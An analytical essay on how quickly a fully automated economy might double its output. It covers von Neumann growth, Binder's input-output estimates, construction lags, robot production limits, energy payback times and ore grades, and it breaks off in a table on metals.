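The economy has to divide its machines between making new machines and making the steel they require. Let x be the share that makes machines. Per machine in the economy, this share uses x tonnes of steel a year, and the rest supply 2(1 − x) tonnes. The two amounts are equal when x is two thirds. Out of 300 machines, for example, 200 make machines and the other 100 make the 200 tonnes of steel needed each year. The stock of machines then grows at a rate of 0.67 a year. Since new machines go to work as soon as they are finished, the stock doubles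 in 0.69/0.67 = 1.04 years. If 10% of machines wear out each year, the growth rate falls to 0.57 and the doubling time rises to 1.22 years.

The proportions matter as much as the machines' speed. If 80% of the machines were set up to make machines, the other 20% would supply only 0.4 tonnes of steel for each machine in the economy. Half of the machine builders would be idle, and growth would fall from 0.67 to 0.4. The von Neumann growth rate is the rate at the best proportions.

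There is a second way to get the same answer, which also works for hundreds of industries. Making one machine a year ties up one machine directly, plus half a machine to produce the tonne of steel. The economy therefore needs 1.5 machines for each machine it adds per year, and 1/1.5 is 0.67. For many industries, let x be the list of their yearly outputs. Then

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Table A gives the materials and services that each industry uses up per unit of output, D gives what it needs to replace worn-out equipment, and B gives the equipment it must own. The last term is the new equipment required for every industry to grow at the rate g. The equation leaves nothing for people to consume. Only one value of g satisfies it with a positive output for every industry, and that value is the fastest growth the economy can sustain. The solution also gives the proportions between industries that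 allow this growth.

### What American production data imply

The numbers for A come from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that he was right to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners later used such tables to study how quickly industry could mobilise for war, which also depends on how fast factories can make equipment for other factories.

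Binder applied von Neumann's calculation to 398 sectors of the American economy, using tables for 2017, the latest available. He took the other numbers from government statistics on equipment, buildings and how fast they wear out. He assumed full automation but no other new technology, so each sector uses the same materials and machinery per unit of output as it did in 2017, with robots and computers in place of its staff.

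The result depends on how many hours plants run. Many factories run only one or two shifts a day, so the same equipment could produce more. Binder took estimates of the possible increase from a Census Bureau survey of factories. In its "emergency" case, plants run around the clock except for maintenance, as in a wartime mobilisation. The table gives annual growth rates, with doubling times in brackets.

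| How fully plants run | Free labour | Central cost of robots and computing | Ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| Full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 (0.90 years) | 0.72 (0.97 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Around the clock ("emergency") | 0.85 (0.82 years) | 0.79 (0.88 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| Every hour of the week, with no stops | 1.38 (0.50 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 years) |

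Binder expects an automated economy to operate somewhere between the last two rows, because robots could do maintenance faster than people, but equipment still has to cool and cutting tools still wear out. His main figure is the more cautious 0.79, which means doubling every ten and a half months.

At central costs, robots and computing hardly slow growth, because they are a small share of output. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, robot manufacturing accounts for 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%. Construction rises from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. In Binder's table, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips cuts the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.46, so that a doubling takes 18 months. Growth is still explosive but much slower, so Binder goes too far when he writes in his later essay that even an increase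 of this size wouldn't significantly affect it.

The detail of the tables makes the result look more precise than it is. The statistics on capital cover only about 70 industries, so each of the 398 sectors takes the capital requirement of the larger industry it belongs to. The calculation also treats the United States as a closed economy, so a machine tool imported from Japan counts as though an American plant had made it by American methods.

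Binder repeated the calculation for 18 rich countries with coarser data, assuming free labour and present working hours. The growth rate for the United States was 0.54 a year, against 0.61 in the detailed tables. The rates range from 0.39 in Germany (a doubling time of 1.8 years) to 0.68 in France (one year), excluding Britain and Ireland, whose figures he considers unreliable. German and French factories don't differ enough in technology to explain the whole gap, so part of it probably comes from the mix of industries or from how statisticians value old buildings and machines. The comparison supports a doubling time of one to two years but can't narrow it further.

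All these rates are maximums for an economy that already produces goods in the right proportions and reinvests all its output. If it reinvested half, it would double about every 20 months. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains that today's economy couldn't start at either pace because it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal.

### Why waiting for factories costs more when growth is fast

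A growth rate of 0.79 assumes that equipment is useful as soon as somebody has made it. In reality, the steel and concrete in a half-built factory produce nothing. Suppose that each unit of capital makes *a* units of new capital a year, and that new capital becomes useful only after a *construction lag* of L years. The equipment that enters service today is then what the economy produced L years ago, when it was smaller. In an economy that grows at the rate g, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL), so

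g = a·e^(−gL)

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation because a given lag slows growth more when growth is faster. One can solve the equation by trial and error. With *a* = 0.8 and a lag of half a year, guessing g = 0.8 gives 0.54 on the right-hand side, so the guess is too high. Guessing 0.59 gives almost the same number back. The lag therefore lengthens the doubling time from about 10 months to 14.

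The table adds longer lags and a second economy, whose equipment is ten times as productive.

| Construction lag | Growth rate if *a* = 0.8 | Growth rate if *a* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 (10 months to double) | 8.0 (1 month) |
| Half a year | 0.59 (14 months) | 2.4 (3.5 months) |
| One year | 0.49 (17 months) | 1.6 (5 months) |
| Two years | 0.38 (22 months) | 1.0 (8 months) |

Equipment that is ten times as productive makes growth ten times as fast if there is no lag, but only four times as fast with a lag of half a year, and less than three times as fast with a lag of two years. So at high growth rates, building faster matters more than having better machines.

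The lag is shorter than the time it takes to build a factory, because builders commit materials gradually. If a factory takes six months, the first materials wait six months and the last hardly wait at all, so the average wait is about three months. Most factories take one to two years to build, which means an average wait of six months to a year. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish in three to six months, and points out that Tesla's car factory in Shanghai took 168 days. That is good evidence that a large building can go up quickly, but weaker evidence about chip factories and chemical plants, where much of the delay comes after the building is finished, as engineers install the equipment and get it to work reliably.

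Lags slow growth in Binder's full model but don't change its general result. With the longest lags he considers, two years for buildings and half a year for equipment, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year. In his preferred case, the lags are six months for buildings and one month for equipment, and mining needs twice as much capital as it does now. Growth is then 0.59 a year, which means a doubling time of 1.2 years. The simple equation gives the same growth rate, but by a different calculation.

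These lags don't include time spent queuing. Binder estimates that a large transformer takes about three months to manufacture, and the rest of today's two-to-three-year wait comes from a shortage of transformer factories. Leaving out the queue is correct when estimating the maximum growth rate, but it would be a mistake when forecasting the first few years, when queues would probably get longer.

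### How a robot economy would change its methods

Businesses chose their 2017 production methods for a world where labour was expensive, interest rates were low and people had to be present at work. Later in his series, Binder estimates how much faster an automated economy could grow if it changed these methods, using only techniques that exist or have existed. He assumes that AI has removed all regulatory delay and cut building times to the fastest anyone has demonstrated. Under these assumptions, and with lags set separately for each sector, the 2017 methods give a growth rate of 0.68.

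Binder is most confident about removing what companies buy only because they employ people. An automated firm needs no offices, payroll department or staff lunches, and its trucks need no cabs. Removing these purchases alone raises the growth rate to 0.88. Most of the capital saved is in office and commercial buildings. The gain depends on strictly full automation, because a site where people still do the last few per cent of the work needs somewhere for them to eat, wash and park.

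Better management adds modestly to growth. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant better than 90% of its competitors gets roughly 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of this gap, because the rest reflects things like pricing, location and measurement error. If robots are cheap, only savings in equipment and materials help growth much. The benefit is uncertain because nobody has directly measured whether the best plants mainly save labour or equipment.

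A further gain comes from equipment that is cheaper but wears out sooner. Suppose one machine costs $100 and lasts 30 years, and another does the same work but costs $80 and lasts ten. At an interest rate of 5%, the durable machine costs $6.40 a year over its life and the other costs $10.20, so a company today buys the durable one. In an economy that grows at 70% a year, investors would expect a similar return on their money. The yearly costs would then be $70 and $56, so the company would buy the cheaper machine. By the time it wore out, the economy would have grown so much that the cost of replacing it would be tiny by comparison.

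How far engineers could take this is much less certain. Binder thinks a 10% reduction in capital across the economy is probably conservative. His more ambitious case sets a limit for each type of equipment, but the AI model Claude estimated those limits, and no measurements support them. Binder isn't sure manufacturers could achieve them.

Cheap labour would also make it worthwhile to use more workers and less machinery. Binder estimates that robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of present wages. Economists have only estimated how companies respond to small changes in wages, and Binder warns against taking the results seriously for a fall of 92%.

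Binder therefore also uses American input-output tables, which go back to 1947. With free labour, the methods of that time would have allowed growth more than twice as fast as those of 2017, because companies have since replaced workers with machinery. In his illustration, a steel mill of 1947 employs 50 people where a modern one employs five, but it needs less equipment per tonne of steel, so it is the better investment when robots are cheap.

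For each product, Binder lets the economy choose the cheapest method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. Only 97 of the 398 sectors make products similar enough to compare. He is most confident about goods he can measure in physical units, such as tonnes of aluminium or kilowatt-hours of electricity. He is less confident where the product has changed over the years, and least confident where he has to compare sales adjusted for inflation, as with most machinery. The adjustment may not account for differences in what a 1987 pump and a 2017 pump can do.

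The table shows the growth rates when he combines these changes. He leaves the separate estimate for cheap labour out of the historical rows because older methods already use more labour, so including it would count the same effect twice.

| Production methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Those of 2017, with fast construction | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without offices and services for staff | 0.88 | 9 months |
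| Also with better management, shorter-lived equipment and more labour | 1.28–1.41 | about 6 months |
| Older methods for the most comparable goods, without offices and services for staff | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Older methods for all 97 sectors, with better management and shorter-lived equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

Binder concludes that an automated economy could grow at a rate between 1 and 2 a year, doubling every four to eight months. The slow end of this range is much better supported than the fast end. He reaches 1.12 using the change he trusts most and the products he can compare best, whereas every figure above 1.6 depends on several uncertain gains at once. He also hasn't recalculated how higher mineral and fuel costs would affect the results for the new methods.

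Even the fast end is only about as fast as software efficiency doubles now, before AI has taken over AI research.

### Two rougher estimates

Davidson and Hadshar at Forethought reached a similar doubling time with much less data. They asked how quickly robots and other machines could double in number with today's physical technology if AI could already control them as well as people control their bodies.

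Their first method divides the value of factories by the value of what they produce in a year. In 2022, American manufacturing used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add $2.6 trillion of value, which gives 2.1 years. (Their page prints both dollar figures in billions, which can't be right, since all private equipment and non-residential buildings in the country were worth about $27 trillion in Binder's data.) The table on their page shows the ratio upside down, as output divided by capital, which would give half a year, but their text uses it the right way round and gets about two years.

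The 2.1 years is how long the factories would need to produce their own value if nobody reinvested any of the output. If each new machine went to work at once, the doubling time would be 0.69 × 2.1, or about 1.4 years, before allowing for wear. Davidson and Hadshar also adjust for the time it takes to build factories and for the need to replace human labour, which is roughly half the cost of making physical capital. They expect the gain from working at night to outweigh the cost of the robots that replace human workers. They also think very capable AI managers could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their overall estimate is a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

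The second method starts from a robot's payback time. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour does work worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. Here too, the table on their page has the ratio upside down. The robot's cost should be divided by its yearly earnings, since otherwise a more expensive robot would appear to pay for itself sooner.

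Davidson and Hadshar then lengthen the five-month estimate. The price of a robot today includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, because the owner spreads the factory's cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of factories has to double every year, the whole cost must in effect be recovered from the first year's robots, and the charge becomes ten times as large. If it has to double every two years, the charge is five times as large. A robot earns nearly five times as much in two years as in five months, so earnings and costs roughly balance at that pace. Building factories in weeks would also cost far more than building them in a year or two. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour in robot manufacturing brings it back to about a year.

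The size of the corrections shows how rough the method is, and Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on it than on the first. Their overall estimate of the doubling time is "on the order of a year" in the main text of the note, but "a few years, rather than months or decades" at the end of the appendix. For comparison, they say the number of robots in the world last took six years to double, and solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years. The makers of those products drew workers, materials and factory space from the rest of the economy, which isn't possible when the whole economy has to double.

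### What the agreement is worth

Several calculations give about a year, but they aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Forethought credits its first method to Binder and to Constantin Arnscheidt, whose earlier work also went into Binder's series. Forethought's first method and Binder's series both use capital statistics from the same American agency. If those statistics undervalue old factories, or if prices are a poor guide to the physical machinery behind them, both estimates are wrong in the same direction. The robot payback method uses other data, but it gives a year only after corrections that rest largely on judgement.

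All of them also assume that a new factory would be as productive as the average existing one. Existing factories are on sites chosen for their suitability, with roads, water, a grid connection and trained suppliers. Binder allows for some of this by adding about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power supply to the capital that industry needs. He can't include permits or the neighbours' consent, because industry can't manufacture them.

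Above all, every estimate assumes full automation and uses no evidence about whether or when robots will be able to do all the work. The person who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder writes that anyone who predicts slow growth is implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and that this prediction may be right. But growth could also stay slow after full automation if governments blocked construction or if the machines' owners preferred to consume the machines' output.

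Nobody has yet measured the growth rate directly. Doing so would require timing how long a group of automated plants takes to produce everything needed for a second group, including the parts and materials that plants now buy from outside. No such group exists, and the closest substitutes, such as a car factory built in 168 days, depend on thousands of suppliers that didn't have to double at the same time.

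## How long would the change from today's economy take?

The fastest-growing automated economy would consist largely of machine shops, metal works, power stations and building sites. A rich country today has mostly houses, shops, offices and hospitals, because its people spend most of their income on themselves. To reach Binder's fastest-growing mix, the United States would have to make about 16 times as much machinery, even if its total output stayed the same. A superhuman AI that knew which factories to build would still have to start with the few machine tools, metal plants and robots that exist. Output could double every year only after this change.

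### AI directing human workers

Until there were enough capable robots, AI would have to act through people. It could advise each worker in real time, use recordings from workers' phones and sensors to redesign whole factories' processes, and coordinate large projects, changing the plan whenever a team fell behind. Davidson and Hadshar at Forethought guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three factors to get 12, then round down.

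| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | Very productive firms produce 1.7 to 3.7 times the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | A guess about how many office workers would switch |

The evidence for each factor is weak. For the first, Davidson and Hadshar base their estimate on studies of mostly manual jobs, assume that performance follows a normal distribution, and look three standard deviations above the mean. AI would therefore have to raise the average worker to roughly the level of the best worker in 700. One critic objected that the true distribution may have a long tail of extraordinary workers, which would make the estimate far too low. The usual reply is that measured output in ordinary jobs looks normally distributed, and that long tails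 appear mainly in elite intellectual work. But the note also cites a study in which workers three standard deviations above the mean are 25 times as productive as the median, so the figures in its own sources differ widely.

The factor of three for better organisation is the most doubtful. Productive firms often have better equipment, which advice can't supply, and they may also employ better workers, an advantage already included in the first factor. Binder's assumption about better management, described earlier, implies a gain of only about 17%.

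Critics also doubted that the manual workforce could double. Manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so even if every office worker switched, the manual workforce would grow by much less than 50% in many countries. Subsistence farmers could move to factories if tractors replaced them, but many office workers might rather live on benefits than do manual work.

All these workers would also need equipment. If the stock of machines stays the same, doubling both the number of workers and what each can do multiplies output by 4^0.6, or 2.3, using the earlier labour elasticity of 0.6. Including Binder's 17% raises that to about 2.7. Economists don't estimate such elasticities for changes this large, but a roughly threefold gain seems easier to defend than a tenfold one.

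Some critics saw little point in this stage, because a superhuman AI could take over existing factories and drones instead of instructing people. Whether it could do so depends on how many useful machines exist when it arrives and how quickly manufacturers can make more.

### How quickly could manufacturers make robots?

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, so that demand is enormous and funding is not a constraint. They start from these estimates of current production.

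| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid robot production kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière put little trust in this trend, because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity. Quadruped robots are a better guide because companies already use them for inspection and security, and Chinese manufacturers sell basic models for about $1,600.

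To see how much a surge in demand could speed up production, they compared yearly growth before and after several shocks.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
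| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones, Ukraine war | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, Ukraine war | None | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |

The estimate uses a range of 1.4 to 2.2, taken from the most comparable cases. Quadruped production now grows about 2.3-fold a year, so a shock of this size would raise that to between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold, doubling production every five to eight months. For arms, drones and wheeled robots, the doubling time would be 10 to 16 months. The range leaves out the rubber and drone cases, so the historical record varies more than this suggests. Wartime governments could order car makers to build tanks, but a robot boom might attract more money than any of these programmes did.

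Building new factories would delay the first increase. Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production. Binder's figure of 168 days presumably covers only the building. Denain and Rivière expect a robot factory built with unlimited money to take six to nine months in China, where 10 to 12 is more usual, and two years or more in most Western countries. In the West, converting an existing car plant is faster than building a new factory, at six to ten months. Ford converted a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

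By one estimate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff. These numbers are small for a world industry, but they assume that Agility Robotics' factory will reach 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year, and it now makes at most 500. Agility also plans to employ 500 people in the factory's 70,000 square feet. At that density, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000 staff, though larger plants would presumably need fewer people for the same space.

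A shortage of precision reducers could also limit production, though cameras, bearings and batteries are plentiful. A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint that trades speed for force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. The study's fairly simple humanoid contains six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year. Even if robot makers bought them all, they could build only 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the output of 2025. The supply of cycloidal reducers, another type, would limit production to the same number. Elaborate hands would make the shortage worse, since Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand.

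Reducers are much easier to make than chips because they need to be accurate only to micrometres, rather than nanometres, and don't require clean rooms. Existing expansion plans point to about a fourfold increase by 2030, and Denain and Rivière think a demand shock could make that 10-fold to 30-fold. Their estimates below assume that the shock comes at the end of 2027 and give the yearly production rate three years later.

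| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | At or beyond the likely limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

A robot that never stopped could work as many hours as 4.4 employees. Ten million humanoids could therefore replace the working hours of 44 million people, if they were as fast as people and seldom broke down. That is a small fraction of the billions who do physical work, but it would be plenty to staff new robot factories.

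The study leaves out robots that build robots, and it assumes ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion without help from superhuman AI. Both omissions make its projected expansion too slow in the later years. They matter less for the first year or two, when there are few robots to help and the factories are still under construction.

### How a small automated sector catches up

An automated economy needs mines, smelters and power stations as well as robots. Binder modelled how long the whole change would take, starting with a simple version in which investors put a share of the old economy's output into a separate automated sector.

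Let K be the automated sector's capital, Y the yearly output of the old economy, s the share of Y that investors divert, and g the von Neumann growth rate. The sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital grows by gK a year, plus the sY that comes from outside:

dK/dt = gK + sY

If the sector starts with nothing and Y stays constant, the solution is

K(t) = (sY/g)·(e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. If it needs k dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, this happens when K = kY. Solving for the time gives

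t = (1/g)·ln(1 + gk/s)

The table uses k = 3, roughly the ratio of capital to output in the United States.

| Share of GDP invested | g = 0.4 | g = 0.6 | g = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 5.8 years | 4.5 years | 3.7 years |
| 1% | 12.0 years | 8.7 years | 6.9 years |
| 0.1% | 17.7 years | 12.5 years | 9.7 years |

The middle column is close to Binder's own results of about five years at 13% and about twelve years at 0.1%. He treats 13% as a rough maximum because it is the share of American GDP that private investors now spend on buildings, equipment and housing. The rest of the economy makes consumer goods and services that would be useless to the automated sector.

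The share invested has only a limited effect on the timing because the sector soon grows mainly by its own production. At g = 0.6, investing a tenth as much delays the doubling by only about four years. So a country that was merely reluctant to invest would fall behind by a few years.

Setting k, the capital needed per dollar of annual output, at 3 is somewhat pessimistic. A sector that grows by 60% a year from its own output must produce at least 60 cents a year for each dollar of capital, so k is at most 1.67. At 1.67, the doubling at 13% takes 3.6 years. The bigger problem is that the model treats all investment as interchangeable. Investors can't shift money from housing to machine tools unless somebody can make the extra tools.

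### Why the first doubling is the slowest

In the earlier example of an economy that makes only steel and machines, the wrong mix delays growth. The economy doubles in just over a year when two thirds of its machines build machines.

Suppose instead that the economy starts with 270 machines that can only make steel and 30 that build machines. Steel is plentiful, so the owners assign every new machine to building more machines. The number of builders doubles every 0.69 years, but it starts so small that the total number of machines takes 2.4 years to go from 300 to 600. By then the proportions are nearly right, and the next doubling, to 1,200, takes only 1.1 years.

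Binder did a similar calculation for 71 sectors of the American economy. An imaginary planner decides at each moment how much of each sector's capacity to use and where to add more. No sector can produce more than its installed equipment allows, and the planner must keep supplying people with everything they consume today. What the planner ultimately wants to produce hardly matters over a long enough period, because the best plan is to move to the fastest-growing mix of production first and switch to the desired goods near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, by analogy with a driver on a long journey who goes out of the way to reach a motorway.

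In the model, machinery and metal production double within months, because the United States makes so little of either compared with what rapid growth requires. Construction takes longer, and energy utilities are the slowest of the important sectors. Utilities are already a large part of the economy, so there is less spare output to redirect to them, and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder uses energy to measure the size of the whole economy because all production requires it. The table shows how long energy output takes to multiply, without allowing for construction lags.

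| Assumptions | Twofold | Fourfold | Eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants run as they do now | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| Robots and computing at central cost, plants run as they do now | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| The same cost, plants run around the clock | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

Running plants around the clock saves nearly two years, but people would have to work the night shifts at first because there would be hardly any robots. Binder expects factories to hire more people during the boom. He also expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first as investors compete for machinery and builders, and higher prices would make it worthwhile to restart idle plants.

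The first row also makes a rapid tenfold gain from AI-directed workers look unlikely. Even if labour were free and unlimited, energy output would take over four years to double at present working hours, because new power stations require equipment that the economy can't yet make in sufficient quantity. Better advice could help workers get more from existing plants, but most of a tenfold gain would have to wait until new ones were built.

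The number of robots in the model passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. The fourth-year figure is at the high end of what the Epoch AI study would imply. If humanoid production reached 5–10 million a year after three years and doubled in the fourth, manufacturers would have made between 10 and 20 million. So robot production might delay the start a little, but energy and materials would limit growth for longer.

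Taking over existing property wouldn't speed up the change much. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, and Binder let the planner dismantle them and reuse the parts. Even if an unrealistically high share of their value was recovered, energy output doubled at most a few months sooner. Most of these assets are already in use, and many of the rest are houses, which aren't useful for making turbines. Davidson and Hadshar expect existing factories to speed up the first growth in robots, and the conversion of car plants supports this. Both findings can hold because robot making is a small industry that a few converted factories could enlarge greatly, while power generation is already a large industry.

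### What if people consume more?

The results so far assume that people gain nothing from the boom for years. By the fourth year, the planner reinvests almost 90% of output, and no real country would accept that for long. Binder therefore also limited the share of output that the economy can save, while keeping consumption at or above today's level. The table combines these limits with construction lags, for plants that run around the clock. As before, the lag is about half the time a project takes to build. Each cell gives the time to double energy output, then the time to quadruple it.

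| Largest share of output saved | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effective limit | 2.4, then 3.8 years | 4.1, then 6.0 years | 5.6, then 7.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6, then 4.5 years | 4.3, then 6.6 years | 5.8, then 8.4 years |
| 30% | 3.8, then 6.6 years | 5.3, then 8.5 years | 6.7, then over 10 years |

Binder considers four to five years most plausible for the first doubling. If half of output is saved and the lag is half a year, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Energy output would grow by an average of 17% a year during the first doubling, compared with about 3% for world electricity use now.

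Limiting savings to 50% of output delays the first doubling by only about two months, because the economy can't yet make enough machinery to use more savings. For the same reason, saving more than about 70% brings no further gain. The limit matters more later, when a larger machinery industry could turn the extra savings into factories. Without lags, energy output would double in under six years even if people kept consuming 80% of output, roughly as Americans do now.

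How much people would save is hard to predict. The standard economic model, which *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies to an economy already in the right proportions, gives

growth rate = (g − ρ)/θ

Here ρ measures impatience, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. With g = 0.79, θ = 2 and no impatience, people would reinvest half of output, which would then double every 21 months. A 10% yearly risk of a catastrophe that destroyed their savings would act like impatience and lengthen the doubling time to two years. But nobody knows whether people would behave like this in such a strange economy, and Binder doesn't rely on the formula for the transition. Saving could be far higher than the formula implies during a military race, or lower if attractive new consumer goods appeared.

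Ordinary demand would probably be enough to support the first few doublings of output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked why the economy would grow so fast if people remained in control, since nobody wants a new car every other day. Others answered that rival states could use unlimited output in an arms race, which the reader thought possible but not an ordinary extension of today's economy.

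### From superhuman AI to a doubled economy

Binder counts from when machines can do all the work, not from when AI becomes superhuman. The total must therefore also include the time until robots are good enough and the time companies need to start using them. The table gives three illustrative cases.

| Case | Wait for capable robots and first factories | First doubling of energy output | Total |
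|---|---|---|---|
| Robots are ready at once, half of output saved, half-year lag | None | 4.3 years | 4.3 years |
| The same economy, but robots need more work | 2 years | 4.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Slow robotics, 30% saved, one-year lag | 5 years | 6.7 years | 11.7 years |

The software explosion described earlier would be over much sooner. If Chan and colleagues are roughly right, AI efficiency could double nine times in about 17 months, before the energy supply had doubled even once in the fastest of the three cases. Machinery and metal production would grow earlier than the energy supply, though, so people in industrial towns might notice the change years before it appeared in electricity statistics.

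Binder calls a few years of slow adoption a "rounding error", given that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. This is reasonable for predicting the date of an industrial explosion. But whenever AGI arrives, slow adoption would lengthen the gap between the intelligence and industrial explosions by the same number of years.

Several things could make the gap longer than the model implies. The model's planner knows the best path from the first day, while real investors would build some of the wrong factories and might hesitate to spend trillions on a new technology. Western construction times of two years or more are closer to the model's one-year lag than to its half-year lag, and using the one-year lag adds about a year and a half to the gap. With only 71 broad sectors, the model could also miss a shortage in precision reducers or chipmaking. It also leaves out permit delays.

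Other simplifications make the modelled change too slow. Binder's lag calculation starts with no projects under construction, although power stations begun earlier would keep opening. A country that already made a lot of machinery and metal would start closer to the right mix, and one that could import machine tools wouldn't have to make them all itself, though the world as a whole can't import them. The economy may also change before AI can do all the work. Orders from data centres already give suppliers a reason to build more turbine and transformer factories, and each one that opens before full automation shortens the wait for power afterwards.

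## Would energy or minerals run short?

In Binder's model of the transition, power supply is the slowest of the important industries to expand. Electricity supply can keep growing, but only as fast as new power stations are built. Later on, an automated economy might also exhaust some fuels or metals. Burning oil depletes a finite stock. With copper, the main problem is rising cost, because miners use the richest deposits first and need more machinery and energy per tonne as the ore gets poorer.

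### How energy payback time limits growth

The *energy payback time* of a power system is the time it needs to produce the energy that went into building it. Suppose it takes 1.5 gigawatt-hours (GWh) to make and install a solar farm that then supplies 1 GWh a year. The payback time is 1.5 years. If all of the farm's output goes into building more farms, it supplies two thirds of the energy for a new one each year, so the number of farms can grow at a rate of at most 0.67 a year. In general,

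growth rate ≤ 1 / energy payback time

The shortest possible doubling time is therefore 0.69 times the payback time, or just over a year in this example. Cheap robots can't shorten this time unless they reduce the energy needed to build a new farm. Growth would be slower in practice, since smelters, trucks and data centres also need energy.

Binder uses the American production tables to estimate payback times for present technology. He gets about 1.6 years for solar power, which limits growth to 0.64 a year, and about six weeks for oil and gas extraction. The times differ because a gas well releases energy already in the ground, while a solar farm has to collect it over many years with manufactured equipment.

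Binder calculates that the economy as a whole could grow at a maximum rate of 1.15 a year with fossil fuels, doubling every seven months. If electricity from solar panels replaces fuel everywhere, the maximum falls to 0.48, a doubling every 17 months. Even free energy would raise the rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because the production of machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

The figure of 1.15 is well above the main estimate of 0.79 in *The AI Industrial Explosion* because it leaves out purchases for human staff. The same change gave 0.88 in the earlier table of production methods, but that table included construction lags, which the 1.15 figure presumably doesn't.

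Binder's first set of calculations also covers other sources of power. Each row of the table supposes that one source supplies the whole economy.

| Source of power | Growth rate at 2023 costs | Growth rate at projected 2030 costs | Doubling time at 2030 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 1.0 years |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 1.1 years |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
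| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

The later solar figure, 0.48, is below the 0.61 for solar without storage, even though leaving out purchases for staff should have raised it. The two calculations must therefore cost the solar equipment differently. Together they suggest that an electrified economy using today's equipment would double every one and a half to two years, before accounting for construction delays. Binder expects a doubling time closer to two years than one.

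Storage could lengthen the doubling time. One reader objected that four hours of batteries is far too little for reliable solar power, and Binder agreed. At 2030 costs, the first four hours add about six months to the doubling time. If every further four hours added the same, storage for a 12-hour night would bring the doubling time to just over two and a half years. This is a crude extrapolation, and factories could need less storage if they did their most energy-intensive work in daylight, though they would then lose part of the benefit of running around the clock. Nuclear plants need no storage for the night, so they put a rough limit on how much a lack of storage could slow growth. But large reactors take a long time to build, and the 1.4 years in the table doesn't include that delay.

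### Poorer ores

Growth is much less sensitive to the rising cost of metals. Copper ore now contains about 0.5% copper on average, so miners process 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal. At 0.25% they would process 400 tonnes, with about twice as much mining and milling equipment. The smelter would need no more equipment, because the mill first concentrates all ore to about the same copper content.

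Binder combines this relationship with data on how much ore exists at each grade to estimate how much more mining equipment a tonne of metal would require in a larger economy.

| Metal | Economy twice as large | Five times | Ten times |
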